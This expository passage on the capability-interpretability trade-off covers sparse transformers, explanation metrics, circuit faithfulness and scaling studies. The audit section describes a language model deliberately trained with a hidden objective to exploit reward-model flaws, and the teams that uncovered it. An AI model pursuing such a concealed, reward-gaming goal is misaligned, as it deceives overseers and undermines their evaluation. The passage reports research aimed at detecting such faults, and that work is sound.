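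A small example shows how the two parts can change in opposite directions. It uses squared error instead of a count of mistakes so that the sums are exact. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days each patient will stay. The patients fall into 50 equally common groups by age and diagnosis, half of them emergency admissions and half planned ones. Within each group, stays vary unpredictably, with a variance of 16. The larger class allows a separate prediction for each group. The restricted class allows only two predictions, one for emergencies and one for planned admissions, which staff can easily remember. Ignoring the other differences between groups adds 4 to the lowest achievable error.

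The hospital predicts each stay by averaging the stays of the relevant past patients. With *m* past patients spread evenly over the groups, the estimation error is 50 × 16/*m* for the larger class and 2 × 16/*m* for the restricted one.

| Past patients | Expected error with 2 predictions | Expected error with 50 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 + 0.32 = 20.32 | 16 + 8 = 24 |
| 200 | 20 + 0.16 = 20.16 | 16 + 4 = 20 |
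| 1,000 | 20 + 0.03 = 20.03 | 16 + 0.8 = 16.8 |
| 10,000 | 20 + 0.003 = 20.003 | 16 + 0.08 = 16.08 |

The restricted model does better with fewer than 192 patients and worse with more. Its expected error will never fall below 20, however much data the hospital collects.

The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues allows for a loss of accuracy, a gain or no difference, although Grote and Buchholz list them among the writers who take the trade-off for granted. In the recidivism example, the restriction seems to add almost nothing to the approximation error. Restricting a language model to a few readable rules would add a great deal, and no reduction in estimation error could plausibly make up for it. The effect of a milder restriction is harder to judge. Language models learn from trillions of words, but a sample is only large relative to the flexibility of the model class, and large networks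 are extremely flexible.

Insisting on a readable model can also make learning much slower. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. If the problem classes RP and NP differ, as computer scientists widely assume, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists. But an efficient algorithm can learn the same rule in a longer form. For example, "(*p* and *q*) or (*r* and *s*) or (*t* and *u*)" is equivalent to eight conditions that must all hold, the first of which is "*p* or *r* or *t*". The algorithm starts with every possible triple of this kind and discards those that some positive example violates. With 20 yes-or-no properties, it has to consider up to 64,000 triples, and the remaining list may be too long for anyone to understand.

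The short rule and its longer equivalent give identical answers, so in principle readability does not reduce accuracy. The difficulty is finding the short rule. This is also a problem for Rudin's argument, because a Rashomon set could contain a readable model that nobody can find in a reasonable time.

### Do prediction and understanding compete in science?

Scientists often use a model to understand something else, and some philosophers think that accurate but opaque models make this harder. Mazviita Chirimuuta's main example is predicting arm movements from activity in the brain's motor cortex. A method from 1986 assigns each neuron a preferred direction, weights each direction by how strongly its neuron fires, and adds the results. A neural network from 2012 predicts the movements more accurately but is far harder to follow. Chirimuuta concludes that models of neural systems can be very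 intelligible or predictively accurate, but not both. She argues that writing out the trained network's equations would not help much, because they contain so many interacting terms that nobody could develop an intuition for what changing one would do.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but deny that neuroscientists who use such models will understand less about the brain. They hold that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and intervene in it. A complicated model may help with all three even if its users only partly understand it.

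Crook and Kästner illustrate this with a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two variables, and he understands his model perfectly. Alice has a model with five variables, but she leaves one out and sometimes gets the arithmetic wrong. They say that her predictions can still be better than Bob's. As a numerical example, suppose that the behaviour equals 0.8*f*₁ + 0.9*f*₂ + 0.7*f*₃ + 0.2*f*₄ + 0.1*f*₅, where the factors are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If Bob predicts *f*₁ + *f*₂, his average squared error is 0.59. If Alice uses the first four terms correctly, hers is 0.01, so she could make quite a few arithmetic mistakes and still predict better than Bob.

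The example shows that partly understanding a good model can lead to better predictions than fully understanding a poor one. But Chirimuuta never denied that complex models predict well, and the example doesn't test whether Alice can answer more questions or intervene more successfully. Crook and Kästner accept that it is an empirical question whether complex models deepen understanding in practice.

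There is some evidence that a complex model can be both more accurate than a simple one and informative. In his 2001 article, Breiman analysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, where a random forest made errors in 12.3% of cases and a standard regression in 17.4%. He then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much the forest's error rose. The variables this identified as important were different from those that had looked important in the regression. Breiman argued that a model doesn't have to be simple to provide reliable information about how variables are related.

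Crook and Kästner's own example is InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers found that more than 50,000 of its parameters detect curves using an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences. They then rebuilt that part of the network by hand. In a separate study of macaque monkeys, neuroscientists found brain cells that respond to features closely resembling those in InceptionV1 and proposed using such networks to generate hypotheses about the monkeys' vision.

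Crook and Kästner are probably right that there is no general conflict between prediction and understanding in science. But their argument works best when researchers use a model to study something else. Someone who wants to know why a language model gives a certain answer has to understand the model itself, and Crook and Kästner concede that a trade-off may exist in that case.

### Training networks with few connections

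In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured this trade-off in small language models. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, almost all the weights (parameters) are nonzero. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They started with a dense network and usually lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The idea is that a neuron with few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons.

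The models learned to predict Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still perform well with every other component frozen at its average activation. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights that connect its components, and a model's overall score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes across the tasks. A model with a lower score counts as more interpretable.

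The circuit for closing quotations has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies that type to where the closing mark belongs. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

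What happens to capability, measured by how well the model predicts code, depends on which kind of size stays fixed:

- With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.
- With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the whole network larger improved both. A larger network offers more choice about which connections to keep, and each neuron has fewer of them.

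This complicates Søgaard's claim that size alone can make a network opaque. By this measure, adding neurons made these networks easier to interpret, as long as the number of working connections didn't grow.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but so far they have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond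 tens of millions of nonzero weights. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore still faces a severe trade-off between capability and interpretability.

Gao and colleagues are also trying to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of an opening quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. These results are preliminary and cover only two simple tasks.

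### How much do sparse circuits explain?

A small circuit isn't necessarily one that people understand, and an explanation that correctly predicts a new error is much better evidence of understanding than a low count of connections. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working out each one by hand. One of them decides whether a list of numbers in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it does. Dense models of similar capability make the same mistake.

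The circuits may still misrepresent how the whole model works. Gao and colleagues checked that the model performs much worse without these circuits. A stricter test would replace the supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs, not just with their averages, and they report that their circuits don't fully pass such tests. J. Drori likewise warned in a 2026 post that weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable but unfaithful.

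Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later studied single weights instead of circuits in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then asked a language model to describe those places in a short piece of code, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a description on new text, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it didn't. A good description should recover most of the weight's effect in the first case and very little in the second.

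The best model, from Gao and colleagues, had about 15% of its nonzero weights pass a strict version of this test. Some of the weights that failed may have roles that short code about neighbouring words can't express. In a pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The sparse models did better whichever language model wrote the descriptions, though the percentages varied a lot. The study doesn't match that pair for capability, so it can't show how much accuracy a model loses by being more readable. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters and, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, don't explain what it computes.

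Other researchers have built interpretable transformers in different ways. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. People can understand the result because they already understood the program, so the method doesn't help with abilities that nobody knows how to program. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed the function that determines how strongly each neuron responds. After the change, more neurons each responded to a single recognisable concept, with no loss in language performance. But they found signs that the change had made some features harder to see.

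## How is a model's opacity measured?

The same network can be clear by Søgaard's standard and opaque by ARC's stricter one, so calling a model opaque isn't very informative without saying to whom it is opaque, what tools that person has, and what their purpose is.

Researchers measure opacity indirectly, by testing how well a person or a program does some task that should require understanding the model. They do this because a model's opacity depends on who is studying it, what tools they have and what they want to do. A feature that responds to one type of bone fracture may be obvious to a radiologist but meaningless to anyone else. Training a sparse autoencoder on a language model may reveal readable features even when its neurons look like a jumble. A player who knows KataGo's weakness understands the Go program well enough to beat it, but not to play like it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic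 Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likewise ties understanding to what an explanation lets people predict and to the practical goals it serves.

### Can people predict what activates a unit?

One kind of test comes from experimental psychology. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants looked at images that strongly activate one unit of an image classifier, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) ran this kind of test on a larger scale with crowd workers. To keep the questions about a unit comparable, it sorted the unit's top images into nine groups by activation and drew one example from each.

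Other versions change the task or replace the human participants. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) covered up different parts of an image and asked people which change would affect a unit's activation less. They had to predict the effect of an intervention, which is harder than spotting a resemblance. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a program to judge how similar the images are. This is much cheaper than paying participants, but it only measures human understanding if the program's judgements match people's.

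In the two-way choice, participants can sometimes answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. They also see images that activate the unit very little, and if these all show corn, they can rule out a new image of corn. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the feature. Guessing would have produced a score of 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on a model called ResNet-50 and 53.6% on one called ViT-B/32. Measured against these baselines, scores in the 2023 study were more than 26 points higher for ViT-B/32 and 23 points higher for ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 had seemed slightly easier to interpret from the raw scores (83% against 80%).

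Colin and colleagues use two tasks that don't offer a choice of answers. In one, participants study a feature's top images, with heatmaps that show where it is active, and then click where they expect to find it in a new image. Let *p* be the clicked point's percentile among all the points in the image, ranked by activation, and let *m* be the percentile of the average activation. The score is:

- 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*
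- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

Suppose a feature is active only in a small area, so that its average activation is higher than the activation at 80% of the points. A click at the 95th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875, and a click at the 40th scores 0.25. A point with average activation always scores 0.5, which makes small and widespread features easier to compare.

In the other task, participants describe the feature in their own words. CLIP, a neural network trained to match pictures with text, then rates how well each description fits the parts of the images where the feature is most active. CLIP is also one of the six models under test, but the results were broadly similar with six other networks as raters. Colin and colleagues also check whether different people give similar descriptions.

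Participants also rated their confidence, which was highest for the features of a model called DINOv2, even though they located those features least accurately and agreed least about what they were. People's sense that they understand a feature is therefore a poor measure of whether they do. Passing all these tests shows only that someone knows what activates a feature, and they may still not know what the model does with it.

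### Can a written explanation predict activations?

Large models have too many features for people to test one by one. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to do this instead. One model reads passages in which a neuron is active and writes a short explanation, such as "words about cooking". Another model uses only the explanation and some text to predict how active the neuron will be on each word. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

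This simulation takes a lot of computation, so many researchers now use simpler tasks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. In *detection*, a language model reads the explanation and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the model sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether those are the words that activate the feature.

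These scores compare how active a unit is on each input with whether the explanation applies to that input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how much the score depends on the method of comparison. Its example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. *Recall* is the share of activating images that fit the explanation. *Precision* is the share of images fitting the explanation that activate the unit. *Intersection over union* is the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one.

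| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A common way to check an explanation of a unit is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the explanation fits. This measures only recall, the share of activating images that the explanation covers, so it favours explanations that are too broad. If a unit responds to pets, for example, "animal" has the same recall as "pet". Measuring only precision, the share of images fitting the explanation that activate the unit, would not be enough either, because "dog" would score as well as "pet".

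Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two checks for any scoring method. One randomly deletes half of the labels marking where a concept is present, and the other adds labels where the concept is absent. A reliable score for a correct explanation should drop in both cases. Of 18 scoring methods, only five passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues regard the checks as a minimum, so a method that passes could still be unreliable.

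Even correlation fails if the test inputs are badly chosen. To save money, researchers often test an explanation on the inputs that activate a unit most, plus some random ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" is too broad, but it still gets a high score.

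For example, suppose the feature is active on 100 words in a million, and "stop" occurs 1,000 times, including those 100. The explanation's precision is only 10%. But a test on five active words and five random ones would include one of the 900 counterexamples less than once in 200 tries, and otherwise the explanation would get a perfect score. This problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

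An accurate explanation may also have nothing to do with what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. In many cases, especially among the larger models, explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, scores fell almost to chance.

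The explanations for the random networks may still be true, because a random network passes on some information about which word it has received. "Active on the word 'stop'" can correctly describe one of its features. Features of random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to more varied words. The experiment shows that a high average score is weak evidence of learned computation unless random networks score much lower, but it doesn't show that explanations of trained models are false.

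### How much of the model does an autoencoder preserve?

Good explanations of individual features might still cover only a small part of what a model does. To measure the rest, researchers replace the activations at one point in the model with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and see how much worse the model predicts text. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes three runs of the model on the same text:

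1. A run with the original activations gives the *original loss*.
2. A run with the autoencoder's reconstructions gives the *reconstructed loss*.
3. A run with zeros in place of the activations gives the *ablated loss*.

The score is:

- share of loss recovered = (ablated loss − reconstructed loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, and a perfect one scores 100%. The measure is still used, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies it to 1,000 passages held out from the autoencoder's training.

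Suppose the ablated loss is 10.0, the reconstructed loss is 2.4 and the original loss is 2.0. The share recovered is (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 7.6/8.0, or 95%. This share is high mostly because the ablated model is so bad. A model could get the same loss of 10.0 by guessing evenly among about 22,000 words. With the remaining gap of 0.4, the reconstructed model typically gives the correct word only about two-thirds of the probability that the original did. That gap may be as large as the one between a strong model and a much weaker one.

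A different baseline can change the score even if the autoencoder stays the same. If researchers replaced the activations with their average instead of zeros, the ablated loss might be 4.0. The share recovered would then be (4.0 − 2.4)/(4.0 − 2.0), or 80%.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model when it was released in 2023. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. They consider this comparison more natural than the percentage, and it is easier to interpret. However, it requires a series of models of different sizes, which outside researchers often lack.

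Perfect reconstruction wouldn't guarantee understanding either. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything exactly by giving each pattern of activations its own feature. This would reveal no structure, much like the table of the best move in every Go position. So a reconstruction score is informative only alongside the number of features and some evidence that people can understand them.

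### How small and how faithful is a circuit?

To test a proposed circuit, researchers choose a task, switch off every component outside the circuit and see how well the model still does. They often score its faithfulness with a formula like the one for loss recovered:

- faithfulness = (circuit's performance − performance with everything off) / (whole model's performance − performance with everything off)

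Researchers then count the components or connections that are left, as OpenAI's did when they found nine connections in the circuit for closing quotations. The count is meaningful only for a stated level of performance, because accepting more errors allows a smaller circuit.

Researchers can also switch a component off in several ways, such as setting it to zero, freezing it at its average or giving it the value it has on some other input. In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that seemingly small choices like these can change faithfulness scores considerably. The score can exceed 100% if the circuit leaves out components that were making the model worse.

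### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

A perfect faithfulness score doesn't mean that a circuit is the only explanation. Consider a small network that decides whether two inputs, *x* and *y*, are different. Each input is 0 or 1, and the network has four internal units in two pairs:

- counting pair: max(0, *x* + *y*) − 2 × max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)
- comparing pair: max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*)

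Each formula gives 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network averages the two results and outputs "different" if the average is above 0.4. Switching off either pair makes the average 0.5 for different inputs and 0 for matching ones, so every output is still correct. Each pair on its own is therefore a perfectly faithful circuit. Yet the pairs use different algorithms and share no units, and the whole network uses both.

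In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity throughout a set of networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks performed tasks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. For example, a unit that is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high means "true", but "or" if low means "true".

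They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for activations that behave like its variables. They tested each match by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Different algorithms could pass this test perfectly on the same network, and one algorithm could match several sets of activations.

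These experiments prove that the usual criteria don't always pick out a single explanation. They don't show how many rival explanations a large network allows, because nobody can list all the candidates. More tests can rule some of them out. In the example above, a researcher could change max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) from 0 to 1, which would lower the network's output by 1. Someone who believed that only the comparing pair mattered would expect no change.

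The ambiguity matters more for some purposes than for others. Knowing either circuit is enough to predict the example network's answers. But an engineer who wanted to remove the network's ability to tell inputs apart would have to know about both, since disabling one would leave that ability intact.

### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Finding a circuit with 50 connections doesn't rule out one with 20. A network with only 100 units has about 10^30 possible subsets of units, so checking them all is impractical. A cleverer search might avoid most of that work, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that there are limits to what it could achieve.

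Multilayer perceptrons are a basic type of network that also forms part of transformers. Finding the smallest circuit that preserves such a network's output on even one given input is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem harder still. Many versions stay hard even when the network has few layers, or when the circuit only has to be guaranteed close to the smallest.

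The proofs are about the worst case, since they apply to methods that must succeed on every possible network. Training may produce networks that are easier to search. A researcher could also find a small circuit through good judgement, and checking that it works on a particular input takes only one run. So the proofs don't show that the circuits in real networks can't be found. They also don't show that people can't understand a network, because understanding one doesn't require the shortest explanation.

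Adolfi and colleagues also show that some easier goals are achievable. One is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works but contains at least one unit whose removal would break it. A researcher can put the units in any order and switch off the first half. If the network still works, the researcher switches off more, and if it fails, switches some back on. Halving the range each time leads to a point where the network works but would fail if the next unit were switched off too. For 1,000 units, this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit might still be far larger than necessary, because only one of its units has to be essential.

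A published circuit size is therefore usually an upper limit. If researchers find a circuit of 100 connections in one model and 1,000 in another, the second model may be more complicated inside, or their search may have worked less well on it. This is a reason for some caution about the sixteen-fold difference OpenAI found between dense and sparse models, though the search probably doesn't account for all of a difference that large.

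### Can investigators find a planted fault?

In an audit, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden fault, and teams of other researchers try to find it without knowing what it is. The score is how many teams succeed and how quickly. This tests whether people understand the model well enough to do something useful, and the organisers know the right answer because they planted the fault.

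Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an audit of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Some training documents claimed, for example, that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and the model then added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams looked for the hidden objective. The three that could inspect the model's parameters and training data found it, and the one that could only send the model messages did not.

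The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data, so we can't tell from their success how readable the model's internals were. A better test of an interpretability tool would compare similar teams with and without it, but four teams are too few for that comparison to show much.

Audits have other weaknesses. The investigators usually know there is a fault to find, unlike in a real inspection. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, particularly if the training data describe it openly. So an audit can show that a method finds some faults, but a team that finds nothing in an ordinary model can't conclude that the model has none.

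### Do neural network explainers reduce opacity?

Many of these procedures rely on one neural network to explain or judge another, and some newer methods do so more heavily. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* replace the features of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary text. One language model turns activations into a written description, and another turns the description back into activations. A more accurate reconstruction is supposed to mean a better description. These descriptions can express much more than a list of features, but both networks are about as opaque as the model they explain.

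Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activations, but not that everything in the text is true. Suppose the activations only represent that a passage is about a European capital, and the description says "Paris". The second network may reconstruct the activations quite well from that word, even though the model never represented which capital it was. In Anthropic's tests, the explainers made up information between 35% and 75% of the time. Anthropic recommends using them to generate hypotheses, which researchers can check in other ways.

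One such check is whether an explainer can find a fault that researchers planted in a model. A natural language autoencoder missed the fault in a model trained to please reward models when researchers had trained the autoencoder on the wrong layer. *Activation oracles*, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models with known secrets, including one that had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. A correct answer in such a test is good evidence that an explainer can extract that kind of information. It is weaker evidence about a model whose secrets nobody knows, since the explainer may not work as well there.

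Researchers can also train an explainer to get high scores. Heap and colleagues describe a 2024 system in which a language model wrote several explanations for each neuron, and the best-scoring ones became training data for a smaller explainer. An explainer trained this way may also learn the score's faults. For instance, if the score mainly measures recall, the explainer will learn to write explanations that are too broad.

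Whether an explainer reduces opacity depends on whether people can check its answers without trusting it. If a program splits 8,633 into 89 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without understanding the program. Similarly, a reader can check the claim that a feature is active after "don't" but not after "please" by writing new sentences and looking at the activations. If an explainer finds claims like this that people would have missed, the model becomes less opaque to them.

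A claim that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to check. If an explainer doesn't mention one, either there is none or the explainer missed it, and a reader can't tell which from its text alone. Someone who accepts the claim anyway has to rely on the explainer's record on other models, without understanding either network, so the opacity has mostly moved from the model to the explainer.

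## Are the internals of more capable models harder to read?

In the early 2020s, researchers had two reasons to hope that bigger vision models would be easier to read. Models trained on more data were making mistakes more like people's, which suggested that they relied on features people would recognise. Larger models also have more neurons, so they might need less *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and each neuron responds to several unrelated things.

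Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested this hope on nine models in their 2023 paper *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, released in 2014 with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about 1 million pictures and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers chose which of two new pictures would activate a unit more. The study covered about 84 units per model, and 30 people judged each unit.

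Scores were around 80% for every model, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs scored slightly lower. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate models did not score higher. When workers saw images generated by computer to activate a unit, instead of real photographs, the more accurate models tended to score lower.

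Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with slightly less extreme pictures, such as those at the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply. People could recognise the pictures that activated a unit most without understanding how it ordinarily behaved.

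The study is decent evidence that scaling brought no large improvement. It is weaker evidence about small differences between models, because how well people can do by elimination varies from model to model. It also tested single neurons, which superposition can make unreadable even if the network's features are clear.

### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues dealt with both problems in 2026 by testing sparse autoencoder features and dropping the two-way choice. They compared six vision transformers. Two were *supervised*, meaning they learned to predict labels people had given to pictures. The other four were *foundation models*, which learn from broad collections of data and serve as a starting point for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching pictures with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone. All six models have the same basic size except the supervised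 ViT-S, which is smaller.

The researchers trained an autoencoder on a layer at or near the end of each model. The autoencoder had 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. They then picked one image from each of 559 broad categories and found the three features that contributed most to classifying it, which gave 1,677 trials per model. Some features were important for several images, so each model contributed between 545 and 1,305 different features, or about 6,000 across all the models. Choosing features this way is fairer than drawing them at random, since an autoencoder may find many features that a model hardly uses.

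About 440 people gave more than 15,000 responses. The analysis uses 13,400 of these, from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. Some participants did the clicking task, and others described features in words, covering about 300 per model.

| Model | Learned from | Click score | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Variance the autoencoder reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
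| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 71.5% |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 71.5% |
| CLIP | Text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 72.6% |
| SigLIP | Text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 89.6% |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 82.1% |

Every model scored above chance, which is 50 for the click score and 0.19 for the fit of descriptions, so people understood something about the features of each. But all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures.

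The foundation models are also better at classifying pictures, but among them, higher accuracy does not consistently go with a lower click score. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet, yet their click scores are about 8 points lower. DINOv3 is one of the most capable of the six models, and its click score matches CLIP's. Across all six, the correlation between click score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Something about how the foundation models were trained seems to matter more than their accuracy, though their training differs from supervised training in both objective and data.

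The gap is also hard to explain by the autoencoders working less well on the foundation models, since they reproduced more of those models' activations than of the supervised models'. When Colin and colleagues retrained the autoencoders from a different random start, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared. But both supervised models were still ahead when only the features that reappeared were counted.

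### What predicts readable features?

The best predictor was *locality*, which is how far a feature's activation concentrates in a small part of the image. For an image with *n* pixels, the measure is:

- locality = (√*n* − sum of activations / √(sum of squared activations)) / (√*n* − 1)

For a feature that is equally active on *k* of an image's 100 pixels and inactive on the rest, the formula reduces to (10 − √*k*)/9. A feature active on one pixel scores 1, one active on 25 scores 0.56, and one active on all 100 scores 0. Locality correlated at 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with the fit of descriptions and 0.82 with the agreement between them. This is probably because people can point to and name a wheel when a feature covers only that, but have to guess what the active areas have in common when it covers half the street.

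Readable models also tended to group things broadly as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. The correlation between readability and agreement with human judgements was about 0.85 for one set of judgements, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for another, where it was not statistically significant. Agreement with people on finer judgements, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, did not predict readability.

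Locality may not be what makes an individual feature readable. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activations were and how well people understood it. Both results could be right, since this one compares units within models and the other compares average features between models. Locality might also be a by-product of some kinds of training that make features readable for another reason. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score is much better than DINOv2's. But descriptions fitted the two models' features about equally well, and the study comparing them didn't vary that part of the training alone.

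With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Seven of the nine correlations between readability and task performance were negative. The strongest, between the fit of descriptions and skill at dividing a picture into objects, was −0.77. A study this small would often miss a real trade-off of that strength. The data therefore rule out only a very tight link between interpretability and task performance, although Colin and colleagues say the two are largely unrelated.

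They also computed 27 correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result for locality is safer because it appears in all three measures of readability, but these measures are closely correlated, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

The choice of layer may favour the supervised models. These models learn categories that people chose, and those categories should matter most in a layer near the output. The results might differ for earlier layers. The study also provides little evidence about size, because its only size comparison is between the two supervised models. The larger one scored higher on two of the three measures.

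### Explaining larger language models

The first results for language models, from 2023, were discouraging. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 and reported that the technique worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Part of the problem was the explaining model, since more capable ones scored higher on the same neurons. Such scores are also hard to compare across model sizes, because Heap and colleagues later found that random networks could score about as well as trained ones.

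In the same year, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Even at this size, existing methods found a small set of components that produce the answer. Working out what those components do was harder. Some of the attention heads among them seemed to represent an option's position in the list, such as "the third item". This explained the heads' behaviour fairly well when the options were labelled A to D, but only partly when the labels were random letters.

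Researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed autoencoders with more features to reach the same reconstruction error. That year, Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on its Claude 3 Sonnet model. The model could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

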